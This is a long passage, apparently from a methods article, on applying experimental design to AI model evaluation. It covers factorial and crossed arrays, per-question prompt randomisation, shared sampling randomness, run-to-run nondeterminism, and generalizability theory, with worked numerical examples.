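Yates's solution was to test every variety with every level of fertiliser. Fisher had recommended such *factorial experiments* in 1926, arguing that nature, asked a single question, "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed". Rothamsted had already used the idea in 1852, when it laid out a barley field with mineral fertilisers in strips one way and nitrogen treatments in strips across them, so that every combination occurred. Almost the whole field contributed to each comparison.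 But the strips were not in random order, so a gradient in the soil could have been mistaken for an effect of nitrogen.

If the factors don't interact, a factorial experiment uses every plot to compare both varieties and fertilisers. It can also detect an interaction if there is one.

### Computing a main effect and an interaction

Yates illustrated the calculation with an experiment on peas. The table gives the total yield, in pounds, of the six plots that received each combination of nitrogen and potash.

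| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen | Gain from nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No potash | 317.3 | 365.1 | +47.8 |
| Potash | 307.5 | 327.1 | +19.6 |
| Gain from potash | −9.8 | −38.0 | |

The main effect of nitrogen is the average of its two gains, (47.8 + 19.6)/2 = 33.7. The main effect of potash is (−9.8 − 38.0)/2 = −23.9, so potash reduced the yield. The interaction is half the difference between the two gains from nitrogen, (19.6 − 47.8)/2 = −14.1. Half the difference between the two gains from potash gives the same number. Each estimate uses all 24 plots. The estimates are twice as large as under the definitions used so far, because Yates measured from one level to the other instead of from the overall average.

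The mean squares for nitrogen and potash were 12.3 and 6.2 times the error mean square, both above the 4.75 needed for significance. The ratio for the interaction was only 2.1, so the interaction may have been due to chance. In such a case Yates recommended using the average gains, unless other experiments showed the same pattern.

He also considered what would follow if the interaction were real. Suppose one experimenter had tested nitrogen only on plots with potash, and another had tested potash only on plots with nitrogen. They would have correctly concluded that potash is harmful. But they would also have put the gain from nitrogen at 19.6 pounds and dismissed it as trivial, even though a farmer who took their advice and left out the potash would gain 47.8 pounds from nitrogen.

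The developer's problem has the same structure, with a choice between two models in place of nitrogen and a choice between two prompts in place of potash. Testing both models with both prompts gives one model's average lead over the other and shows how much that lead depends on the prompt. The estimate of the lead for a single prompt uses only half the runs, so its standard error is √2 times that of the average lead.

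Yates also checked whether treatment effects varied within a field. Of 19 tests, one was significant, about what chance would produce. But he knew that responses to fertiliser varied greatly from farm to farm. An evaluator who gives every model the same ten paraphrases of one prompt could likewise find little interaction and still be wrong about how the models compare on a different kind of prompt.

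### The interaction in the ball bearings

Engineers at the ball-bearing maker SKF wanted to know whether a cheaper cage, the part that holds the balls apart, would shorten a bearing's life. They planned four runs with each cage. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them how to use the same eight runs to also test the heat treatment of the inner ring and the osculation, which is how closely the groove in the outer ring follows the curve of the balls. *Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) used the result to argue for factorial experiments. *The Magic of Multifactor Testing* (Stat-Ease, 2022) lists the eight lifetimes, in hours. The two bearings in each cell of the table differ only in their cages.

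| | Standard osculation | Increased osculation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard heat treatment | 17 and 19 (average 18) | 25 and 21 (average 23) |
| Increased heat treatment | 26 and 16 (average 21) | 85 and 128 (average 106.5) |

Changing the heat treatment alone adds 3 hours, and changing the osculation alone adds 5. Changing both gave an average life of 106.5 hours, whereas additive effects would have given 26. By Yates's formula the interaction is 40 hours, nearly as large as the main effects of 43 for heat and 45 for osculation. Taking logarithms wouldn't remove the interaction, because multiplying the two separate improvements predicts only 27 hours.

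Box thought that manufacturers had missed this improvement for decades because most engineers changed one factor at a time. He also concluded that the cage made little difference, but this is less certain. The two longest-lived bearings differed by 43 hours, and the engineers didn't repeat any runs, so they couldn't tell how much of this difference was chance.

A Latin square would have been a poor choice here. With heat treatment as rows, osculation as columns and the cage as the letter, a 2 by 2 square uses four of the eight runs. One cage is tested with neither change and with both, and the other cage is tested with each change alone. Even if the cage had no effect, bearings with the first cage would average about 62 hours and bearings with the second 22. The engineers would have credited a cage with an improvement that came from the heat treatment and the osculation together.

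### Taguchi's crossed arrays

Crossing four model versions with three prompts, three languages and three scaffolds takes 108 runs. The engineer Genichi Taguchi popularised a plan that needs fewer runs, for designing products that work well despite variations the manufacturer can't control, such as changes in raw material. He distinguished these variations, which he called noise factors, from control factors, the settings the manufacturer can choose. An *inner array* lists combinations of control factors and an *outer array* lists combinations of noise factors. In a *crossed array*, the experimenter runs the whole outer array for each combination in the inner one.

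In an AI evaluation, the model is the control factor, and the prompt, language and scaffold are the noise factors. An orthogonal array of strength 2 can cover three prompts, three languages and three scaffolds in nine conditions. Testing all four model versions under these conditions takes 36 runs, a third of the full crossing. Each version is tested on each prompt three times and on each pairing of prompt and language once.

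The evaluator can then estimate how each prompt affects each version. Of the 35 degrees of freedom, 3 go to the versions and 8 to the conditions. The remaining 24 are split equally among the version-by-prompt, version-by-language and version-by-scaffold interactions and error, with 6 for each. Slides hosted by NIST recommend inner and outer arrays for estimating this kind of interaction.

Some effects are still aliased within the outer array, because each prompt occurs with only three of the nine pairings of language and scaffold. If version A does unusually badly in Hindi with one particular scaffold, part of the loss will look like a weakness on whichever prompt occurs with that pairing. A's overall average is unaffected, because A is tested on all nine pairings and the effects specific to A sum to zero across them. Only an interaction among all four factors can bias the comparison of averages.

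### The statisticians' alternative

Many statisticians criticised crossed arrays. Kunert, Auer and colleagues summarise two objections in *An experiment to compare the combined array and the product array*. First, Taguchi's analysis reduces each outer array to a mean and a measure of variation, which hides which noise factor caused the variation. Second, crossing takes many runs. These allow every interaction between control and noise factors to be estimated, including complicated ones that are probably negligible, but the small inner array usually can't separate the interactions among the control factors.

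The critics preferred a *combined array*, a single plan that includes both control and noise factors. The experimenter then tests different control settings under different noise settings, and can save runs by choosing which interactions to ignore. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) reports one expert's view that crossed arrays were in some sense "half as good". A Latin square with model, prompt and language as its factors is a small combined array, so the engineers' dispute resembles the one about AI evaluation.

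Kunert and colleagues tested both plans on a process that presses a spinning metal sheet into a cup, where the goal was to keep the metal from thinning. They varied six control factors and three noise factors, each at two levels. Each plan got 32 runs. They did the runs in pairs, one from each plan, so that any drift in the machine would affect both plans equally.

The two plans mostly agreed about the average result, but the combined array had an advantage here. In the crossed array, the third-largest effect appeared to come from the radius of one part of the tool's path. The combined array showed that this radius had no effect of its own and that the apparent effect probably came from an interaction between two other factors.

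The plans led to different conclusions about variation. The crossed array indicated that the results would be more consistent if one part of the tool's path were convex, while the combined array weakly suggested the opposite. The researchers therefore made 32 further runs. The variance across the noise conditions was between 0.12 and 0.23 with the convex path and between 0.33 and 0.97 with the concave one, which confirmed the crossed array's finding. The researchers' best explanation involves seven two-factor and three three-factor interactions, most of them too small to detect individually. The crossed array had revealed their joint effect without the researchers having to identify any of them.

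This was only one process, but Li also simulated 10,000 systems with six control and three noise factors, using interactions modelled on published experiments. Depending on the analysis, crossed arrays with 32 runs reduced the variance by an average of 30 or 39 percent, and combined arrays of the same size reduced it by 20 or 24 percent. Crossed arrays still reduced the variance more when Li removed nearly all three-factor interactions.

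Li also reviewed 113 sets of results from full factorial experiments, mostly in engineering. About 41 percent of main effects were large enough to count as active, compared with 11 percent of two-factor interactions and 6.8 percent of three-factor interactions. These shares may be too high, because researchers often run a full factorial only after dropping the factors that seem not to matter. But even at somewhat lower rates, a system with several factors would probably have a few active interactions, because it has many possible ones.

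The engineering results support shared conditions only indirectly. Li blamed the poor performance of combined arrays mainly on interactions among control factors, but a comparison of models has only one control factor. Both studies also judged the plans by how well they reduced variation, whereas an evaluator usually wants to compare averages. The stronger argument for shared conditions in AI evaluation is that they make interactions among the nuisance factors cancel when models are compared.

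Li cites the statistician C. F. Jeff Wu's point that crossing is economical when a noise run costs much less than a control run. This may be true for an evaluator who hosts the models, because trying another prompt on a running model is cheaper than setting up another model. Shared conditions can also take less preparation, since four of them need only four texts, while a 4 by 4 Latin square of prompts and languages needs sixteen.

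### What the Latin square still offers

In those four texts, each prompt appears in only one language. Without the mistake in the Spanish text, every version in the developer's example scores 18 points less with prompt 4 in Swahili than with prompt 1 in English. The developer can't tell from the shared conditions that 6 of these points come from the prompt and 12 from the language. A Latin square estimates both effects from the same number of runs if scores are additive. To separate them under shared conditions, the developer would need at least seven conditions, because the overall average takes one degree of freedom and the prompts and languages take three each. This would require at least 28 runs instead of 16.

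The extra information matters to a developer who also has to decide whether to rewrite the prompts or improve the model's Swahili.

The square also covers all sixteen pairings of prompt and language, so it will include any faulty text, which four shared conditions might miss. But each version is tested on only four pairings under either plan, so the wider coverage helps to describe the prompts and languages more than to compare the versions.

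When effects are additive, combined plans can be extremely efficient. Yates gave the example of weighing seven light objects on a scale that needs a zero correction. The obvious method is to weigh each object alone and take an eighth reading with the scale empty. Yates instead weighed all seven together once, then weighed groups of three in the other seven readings. Each object was on the scale in four readings, and every other object was on it in two of those four and in two of the remaining four. To estimate an object's weight, he subtracted the average of the four readings without it from the average of the four with it, which cancels all the other weights. Both methods take eight readings, but the variance of each estimate is a quarter as large with Yates's method. Yates warned that interactions are rarely certain to be negligible, and that even a scale may have systematic errors.

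Some conditions, such as a person's first attempt at a problem, can't be shared, so the evaluator still needs a Latin square or a similar plan to divide them evenly among the treatments.

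## The case for drawing conditions at random, and the role of sampling seeds

The plans described so far assign one condition to a whole run, in which the model answers every question on the benchmark. With only sixteen runs, the evaluator has to choose the conditions carefully. But a run may contain hundreds of questions, and each can have its own prompt format, worked examples and order of answer options. If software draws these at random for each question, the effects of favourable and unfavourable settings largely cancel within a single run, and the evaluator doesn't need a Latin square. Li and colleagues call this *instance-level randomisation*.

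### A new setting for every question

Li and colleagues randomised four parts of the prompt: the worked examples, the task description, the format (for example, "Question:" or "Here is a question:") and the labels of the answer options, such as A to D or (1) to (4). They didn't vary the order of the options, but an evaluator could randomise that too. For each question, the software draws one version of each part and assembles the prompt. After the model has answered all the questions, the evaluator repeats the run with fresh draws and averages the results over the runs to get the model's score. This score estimates the model's accuracy over all the settings in the pool, whereas a fixed setting may happen to suit one model and not another.

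To show how much a fixed setting can matter, the researchers ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on three benchmarks with eight different sets of worked examples. On each benchmark, a model's best and worst runs differed by 7 to 12 points. The paper reports all six gaps as statistically significant, but the best and worst of eight runs typically differ by about two standard errors by chance alone. Only the two 12-point gaps, with *p*-values below 0.001, are clearly larger than that.

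The argument for randomising each question rests on how the scores vary together. For *n* runs of *m* questions, the variance of the average score is

*v*/(*nm*) + (*m* − 1)*c*/(*nm*) + (*n* − 1)*C*/*n*

Here *v* is the average variance of a single answer, *c* is the average covariance between two questions in the same run, and *C* is the average covariance between two runs. A covariance is positive when two results tend to be high or low together. If a model does well with a certain format, using that format throughout a run raises the scores of many answers at once, which makes *c* positive. Adding questions hardly reduces this term, because (*m* − 1)/*m* is already close to 1. Giving each question its own format makes *c* smaller.

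Runs also vary together if they share some settings, such as when each run has new worked examples but the same format. The variance can't fall below *C*, however many runs the evaluator does. Li and colleagues therefore recommend randomising as many factors as possible.

Suppose a model's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the randomness of individual answers adds a standard deviation of 2 points in a run of 400 questions. If the whole run uses one setting, the standard deviation of the score is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points. If each question has a separate setting, the settings contribute only 3/√400 = 0.15 points, and the total is 2.0 points. To get the same precision with one setting per run, an evaluator would need to average more than three runs, each with a different setting.

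### Similar stability at less than half the cost

The researchers tested seven open-weight models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2-72B, on four benchmarks: Winogrande and HellaSwag (common sense), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning). They used 100 questions from each benchmark or subset. Randomising each question lowered the average correlation between questions from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande. The correlation between runs also fell, from 0.213 to 0.161 on HellaSwag and from 0.096 to 0.073 on Winogrande.

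The direction of these changes supports the argument, but their size is puzzling. An ordinary average correlation of 0.457 would give a run of 100 HellaSwag questions a standard deviation of about 31 points, but the paper reports standard deviations between 2 and 4 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

Reducing the standard deviation of the average score to 2 points took about 6.5 runs with earlier methods and about 3 with the new one. The claim of similar robustness with less than half the computation is based on this comparison. However, the earlier methods varied only one factor from run to run, while the new one varied several and also randomised each question, so the reduction comes from both changes.

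Another of the paper's measures, the *observed reversal probability*, separates them. It is the chance that two models appear in the wrong order, given the true gap between them. The researchers plotted it against the true gap and measured the area under the curve, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the measured gap. When all four factors varied either way, randomising each question reduced the area by 24 percent on BIG-Bench Hard and HellaSwag, 32 percent on Winogrande and 12 percent on MMLU-Pro. If runs are independent, this is equivalent to needing 23 to 53 percent fewer runs. Randomising each question helps, but it accounts for only part of the headline saving on most of these benchmarks.

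### What random settings give up

Instance-level randomisation gives only a rough estimate for any one prompt. If the developer spreads four prompts over 400 questions, each prompt gets about 100. For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, the standard error is 4.6 points for one prompt, compared with 2.3 for the whole benchmark. The prompts also get different questions, so one prompt may look better only because its questions were easier. When the software draws worked examples from a large pool, a particular set may never occur twice.

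A company that has already chosen a prompt should therefore test the models with that prompt. The average over many formats is more useful to someone publishing a benchmark for users who will write their own prompts.

The evaluator can still give every model the same random setting for the same question. Any difficulty that the question and setting create for all models then cancels from the comparison, as it does with shared conditions. Each model's own reactions to the settings don't cancel, but they average out over the questions.

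### Random or balanced allocation

The evaluator can use each prompt for exactly a quarter of the questions, chosen at random, instead of drawing a prompt independently for each question. This prevents a model from getting too many questions with an easy prompt.

The benefit is small when there are many questions. The table uses the developer's prompt effects of +3, +1, −1 and −3 points and a model that answers 70 percent of questions correctly. Both result columns show the standard deviation of the model's score, in points.

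| Questions | Variation from uneven use of prompts | Variation from right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.56 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 1,600 | 0.06 | 1.1 |

Balance removes the variation in the middle column, which is a tenth of a point with 400 questions. This is only a twentieth of the variation from right and wrong answers, however many questions there are, because each answer scores either 0 or 100 while prompt effects are only a few points. In the sixteen-run example, by contrast, each unit was a whole run with a random error of 1 or 2 points, so an unbalanced choice of conditions could easily change the ranking.

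Balancing the number of questions assigned to each prompt takes no extra resources, so there is little reason not to do it. It is most useful for small benchmarks and for single-topic scores based on only a few dozen questions. But if a prompt suits some questions better than others, the score still depends on which questions are assigned to that prompt.

### Dealing out an orthogonal array

An evaluator can also combine random allocation with an orthogonal array. Suppose a benchmark has 450 questions, and the evaluator wants to vary the format, the set of worked examples, the task description and the kind of option label, with three versions of each. The nine-row array from the earlier example balances four factors with three levels each, and here each row describes one kind of prompt. The evaluator shuffles the questions and assigns 50 to each row. Every format then occurs with 150 questions,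 and every pairing of a format with a set of examples occurs with 50. All models get the same assignment. If the benchmark covers several subjects, the evaluator can assign questions to rows separately within each subject.

One run is still too small to compare the formats well. At 70 percent accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two formats is 5.3 points. In each later run, the evaluator can move each group of 50 questions to the next row of the array. After nine runs, every question has been paired with every row, so differences in difficulty between the groups cancel, and the standard error is at most about 1.8 points. This rotation is a 9 by 9 Latin square, with groups of questions as rows, runs as columns and the array's nine prompts as letters.

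The array doesn't save any model calls here, because each question needs one answer whichever prompt it gets. The evaluator could instead spread the questions across all 81 combinations, five or six to each. That is better if software can assemble every combination. The array is worth using when each combination takes work to prepare, as when it needs a human translation, or when the benchmark has too few questions to cover them all.

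### Can a seed be a row or a column?

Prompt formats and languages can be the rows and columns of a Latin square because each level means the same thing for every model. Sampling seeds usually don't. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling code picks one using random numbers that the seed determines. The same random number can produce "yes" in one model and "no" in another if their vocabularies or sampling code differ. Seed 7 therefore doesn't raise or lower scores for models in general, whereas Swahili may be hard for all of them.

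Even when two models have the same vocabulary and start from the same seed, they can use different random numbers at corresponding points in their answers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. Two simulations start from the same seed, but once an extra infection occurs in one of them, later events get different random numbers. Similarly, when one model's answer includes an extra word, the random numbers after it no longer apply to the same points in the text.

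A single model may give different outputs even when the seed is fixed. In a 2023 guide, OpenAI promised only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that commercial services seldom guarantee deterministic seeds. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers fixed seeds a brittle remedy for noise, one that "only works on the exact same model".

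Treating seeds as columns also wastes information. In a 4 by 4 square with prompts as rows and seeds as columns, the analysis would use three degrees of freedom for seed effects that don't exist, leaving six for the error. Without the columns, the same sixteen runs form a randomised block design with nine for the error. It is better to treat seeds as *replicates*, or repeated measurements under the same condition. The evaluator runs each model several times with new seeds, averages the scores and uses their spread to estimate the random error.

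### Coupled token generation

Two models can share randomness if each random number is assigned to a particular token. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) draw a separate number from the Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary at each step. The sampler adds each token's number to the logarithm of its probability and picks the token with the highest total. This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so each model behaves as it normally would. But all the models use the same numbers, so a token that gets a high number has an advantage in every model.

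Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", and model A gives it a probability of 0.7 while model B gives it 0.6. The shared random numbers are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", and each is added to the natural log of the model's probability for that answer. A's totals are −0.16 for "yes" and −0.40 for "no", so A answers "yes". B's totals are −0.31 and −0.12, so B answers "no". Over many draws, both are right 60 percent of the time, both are wrong 30 percent of the time, and only A is right in the remaining 10 percent, so B is never right when A is wrong.

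If the two models drew their random numbers independently, they would disagree 46 percent of the time, with only A right in 28 percent of draws and only B right in 18 percent. A's average lead is 10 points either way. But the variance of the difference is 0.45 with independent numbers and 0.09 with shared ones, so sharing gives the same precision with a fifth of the samples. In general, sharing reduces the variance by twice the covariance between the two models' scores, so it helps only if the models tend to be right or wrong under the same random numbers.

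The savings in actual tests depended on how similar the models were. On college computer science questions from the MMLU benchmark, it took 40 percent fewer samples to estimate the gap between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters with the same accuracy. The saving reached 75 percent for sufficiently similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient demonstration, but they don't need this method, because an evaluator who can see the probabilities of the four options can calculate a model's expected score without sampling. The method should be more useful for longer answers, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues found similar results on school mathematics and programming problems. It suits a developer who compares versions of one model, because the versions usually share a vocabulary and the developer controls the sampler,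 which users of commercial models usually can't do. The random numbers are a condition that all the versions can share, so no Latin square is needed to divide the numbers up.

### When shared randomness changes a ranking

On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, sharing the random numbers doesn't change the expected gap between two models. But it can change a ranking based on win rates, where a judge picks the better of two answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, in which each model's win rate is averaged over both prompts and the model's two opponents.

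| | Chance of the better answer, prompt 1 | Chance of the better answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, independent | Win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 3 ranks first with independent numbers, and model 1 ranks first with shared ones. The ranking with shared numbers matches the models' average chances of giving the better answer, which are 0.70, 0.69 and 0.695. With independent numbers, a weaker model sometimes wins by luck. These wins are common on prompt 1, where every model fails at least half the time, and rare on prompt 2.

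The reversal also depends on the scoring of ties, which don't count as wins in these win rates. If each tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank the three models in the same order, with model 1 first.

The researchers also compared six Llama models on 500 chatbot questions, with ten seeds each and GPT-4o as the judge. With independent random numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model and a copy compressed to 8-bit precision tied for first, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared random numbers, the rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the original model ranked first alone.

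### How much repeated runs differ

Many evaluators try to avoid random variation by setting the *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested this approach with three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination ten times at the temperature recommended for the model and ten times at zero, a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the standard deviation of the score over ten runs, in percentage points.

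| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be chance. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation in any of the six cases. The apparent increases in variation are less certain, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about a quarter. Temperature zero also changed what the test measured. DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

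Models' outputs vary at temperature zero because of rounding. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that the order of the calculations on a graphics processor depends on the hardware and on how many requests it is handling at once. Different orders give slightly different rounding errors, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these errors hardly affect probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Users often can't control the hardware, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

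*M-GATE* still says that temperature zero greatly reduces variance, because only near-ties can change. This is plausible for short answers, but an agent takes many steps, each building on the text before it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

Some newer models don't offer the setting. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected it on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026), and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it.

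The AI models that grade answers also vary. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judge models repeat the same comparisons ten times at temperature zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10 percent. Gemini's changes mostly averaged out, and it put the same models in the top places in all ten repeats. The two Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between repeats.

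Variation between runs can be much larger relative to the differences between models when the evaluation consists of one long task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of a coding agent with a model on improving a program that predicts flight delays, running each pairing 52 times under fixed settings. Each run had a seed number, but no part of the code used it. The score was the chance that the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Its standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread between the averages of the six pairings. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that reliably detecting the differences they saw between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages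 out much of this variation even in a single run.

Repeated answers are most valuable when the models are similar and answer the same questions. Wang separates two sources of noise, the variation among answers to the same question and the choice of questions. Comparing similar models question by question cancels most of the noise from the choice of questions, and in most of the evaluations Wang studied, the variation among answers was then the larger source. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models near 50 percent accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignores which questions each got right. A question-by-question comparison lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it further, to between 2 and 4. More repeats can't remove the remaining noise, because it comes from having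 only 164 problems.

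## The case for treating conditions as a sample: variance components

HumanEval's 164 problems stand for programming problems in general, and the prompts and languages in an evaluation can also stand for larger sets. A developer who tests with four prompts usually wants to know about the many other prompts that users will write, and in that case the four are a sample.

*Generalizability theory* is a set of methods for calculating how far results from such a sample extend to conditions that were not sampled. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s for educational and psychological tests, and published the standard book on it in 1972.

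### Two kinds of study

The *object of measurement* is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, such as the students in an exam or the models in a benchmark. A *facet* is a set of similar conditions under which the measurement could be made, such as the possible essay topics or raters. In a comparison of AI models, the facets are the nuisance factors. A model's *universe score* is its average score over all the levels of these factors to which the evaluator wants to generalise, including those nobody tested.

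What counts as error depends on the object of measurement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a model's unusually good fit with one scaffold is useful information for someone choosing a complete system, but error for someone ranking models.

A *G study* (for "generalizability") collects scores and estimates a variance component for each factor and each interaction. A *D study* (for "decision") uses these components to calculate, without new data, the error of a plan with different numbers of levels.

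*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) describes a writing test in which every person writes on every topic and every rater marks every essay. The G study finds a variance component of 0.25 for real differences between people. The person-by-topic component is 0.15, because some people write better on some topics, and the person-by-rater component is 0.04. The three-way interaction and random error together contribute 0.12. Some topics are also harder and some raters stricter, but this affects everyone equally, so it does not change the ranking.

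With three topics and two raters, the error variance in comparing people is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences between people, here 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. If the examiner can double the amount of marking, using six topics would raise the coefficient to 0.82 and using four raters would raise it to 0.78, so it is better to add topics.

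The organisers of PISA, an international survey of school students, made a similar decision. Four raters marked part of a reading test in several countries. According to *Generalizability Theory* (Verhelst, 2004), no component involving raters exceeded 0.25 percent of the total variance, so the organisers let a single rater mark the rest. The interaction between students and questions accounted for more than half of the variance in every country.

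### Fixed levels and sampled levels

The evaluator has to decide whether the levels of a facet are *fixed* (only these levels matter) or *sampled* from a larger collection. Verhelst describes a student who always takes tests in a noisy school. The noise lowers the student's score every time, so retesting at the same school won't reveal the effect. The effect counts as error only if the score is supposed to hold for other places too.

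Suppose the developer's product works only in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. The languages are then fixed, and an unusually good result for version A in Hindi does not count as error. But if the four languages stand for a hundred others, that result is partly luck, because the developer could have picked Tamil instead. Model-by-language variation therefore belongs in the error only when the languages are treated as a sample, and the same rule applies to model-by-prompt variation when the prompts are.

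Fixing a facet therefore makes any test look more reliable. In Brennan's example, treating the three topics as fixed moves 0.05 of the variance from error to the universe score and raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The test is the same, but the examiner can now draw conclusions only about those three topics.

NIST's *New Report* (2026) makes the same distinction for questions. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is its accuracy on all similar questions. The report applies both measures to 22 models and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

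Few evaluators draw their levels at random from a list. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats just three prompt styles as a sample of all commonly used ones. Brennan accepts that sampling is seldom truly random in practice but considers the assumption a useful idealisation. Bailey's objection to treating experimental units as a random sample applies here too. Four prompts that one developer wrote in an afternoon probably resemble one another more than prompts from four different users would.

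### The variance of a difference between two models

We can use the theory to compare the plans from the earlier sections when both prompts and languages are sampled. Let MP, ML and PL be the variance components for the model-by-prompt, model-by-language and prompt-by-language interactions. Let E be the component for everything else, including the three-way interaction and the random error of a single run.

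In an *n* by *n* Latin square, the main effects of prompts and languages cancel from the difference between versions A and B. A's average still contains *n* model-by-prompt terms. The average of *n* independent terms has a variance of MP/*n*. It also contains *n* terms of each of the other three kinds. B's average contains a separate set of terms, including separate prompt-by-language terms, because A and B never run in the same cell. The variances add up to

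2(MP + ML + PL + E)/*n*.

Now suppose that all the versions share *n* conditions, each with its own prompt and its own language. A and B then have the same prompt-by-language terms, which cancel, as they do under any shared conditions. The variance is

2(MP + ML + E)/*n*.

In a full crossing of *n* prompts and *n* languages, each version has *n*² runs. But A's reaction to prompt 1 is the same term in all *n* languages, so its average still contains only *n* different model-by-prompt terms and *n* different model-by-language terms. Only E benefits from all the runs:

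2(MP + ML)/*n* + 2E/*n*².

The next table uses invented variance components of 4 for MP, 9 for ML, 4 for PL and 16 for E, in squared points. These correspond to typical effects of 2, 3, 2 and 4 points. The last column gives the chance that version B scores higher than version A when A is truly 2 points better, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Plan for four versions | Runs | Variance of a difference | Standard deviation | B ahead of A |
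|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 Latin square | 16 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 31% |
| Four shared conditions | 16 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 30% |
| Four prompts crossed with four languages | 64 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 25% |
| Sixteen shared conditions, each with a new prompt and a new language | 64 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

Shared conditions can't do worse than the Latin square in this comparison, since the two formulas are the same except that the Latin square's adds 2PL/*n*. With these numbers the gain is small, because most of the error comes from differences in how models respond to the conditions and from random variation, which both plans average in the same way.

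The choice between the two 64-run plans matters much more. Full crossing takes four times as many runs as four shared conditions but cuts the variance by less than half, because the developer still has only four prompts and four languages. Unlimited reruns would leave a variance of 2(4 + 9)/4 = 6.5. If E is entirely random error, the developer could get the same 8.5 by running the four shared conditions four times each. Crossing is better than repeating them only because it also averages out the three-way interaction.

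Using sixteen new conditions divides every variance component by sixteen. This plan needs sixteen texts, the same number as the full crossing, but the developer has to find translators for sixteen languages instead of four.

The same principle applies to raters in Brennan's tables. In the writing test, the examiner could use two new raters for each of the three topics instead of the same two throughout. Each person's essays would still be marked six times, but by six different raters. The components involving raters would then contribute (0.04 + 0.12)/6 = 0.027 to the error instead of 0.04.

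### When only a few languages matter

The advantage of new languages disappears if the developer cares about only four languages. The next table gives the variance of a difference for the same components, assuming E is all random error. In the last row, each language occurs four times when the languages are fixed.

| Plan | Prompts and languages sampled | Only prompts sampled | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
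| Latin square, 16 runs | 16.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Four shared conditions, 16 runs | 14.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Full crossing, 64 runs | 8.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Sixteen shared conditions with new prompts, 64 runs | 3.6 | 2.5 | not applicable |

If the languages are fixed and the prompts are sampled, the best of these plans uses sixteen prompts, four in each language. If the four prompts are fixed too, the full crossing includes every combination of interest, so only random error remains.

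Crossing is also better for finding where a model's lead changes. Suppose the developer wants to know whether A's lead over B is larger in Hindi than in English. If both languages use the same four prompts, the prompts' effects on each version cancel, and the estimated difference between the leads has a variance of 16, compared with 20 if each language uses different prompts.

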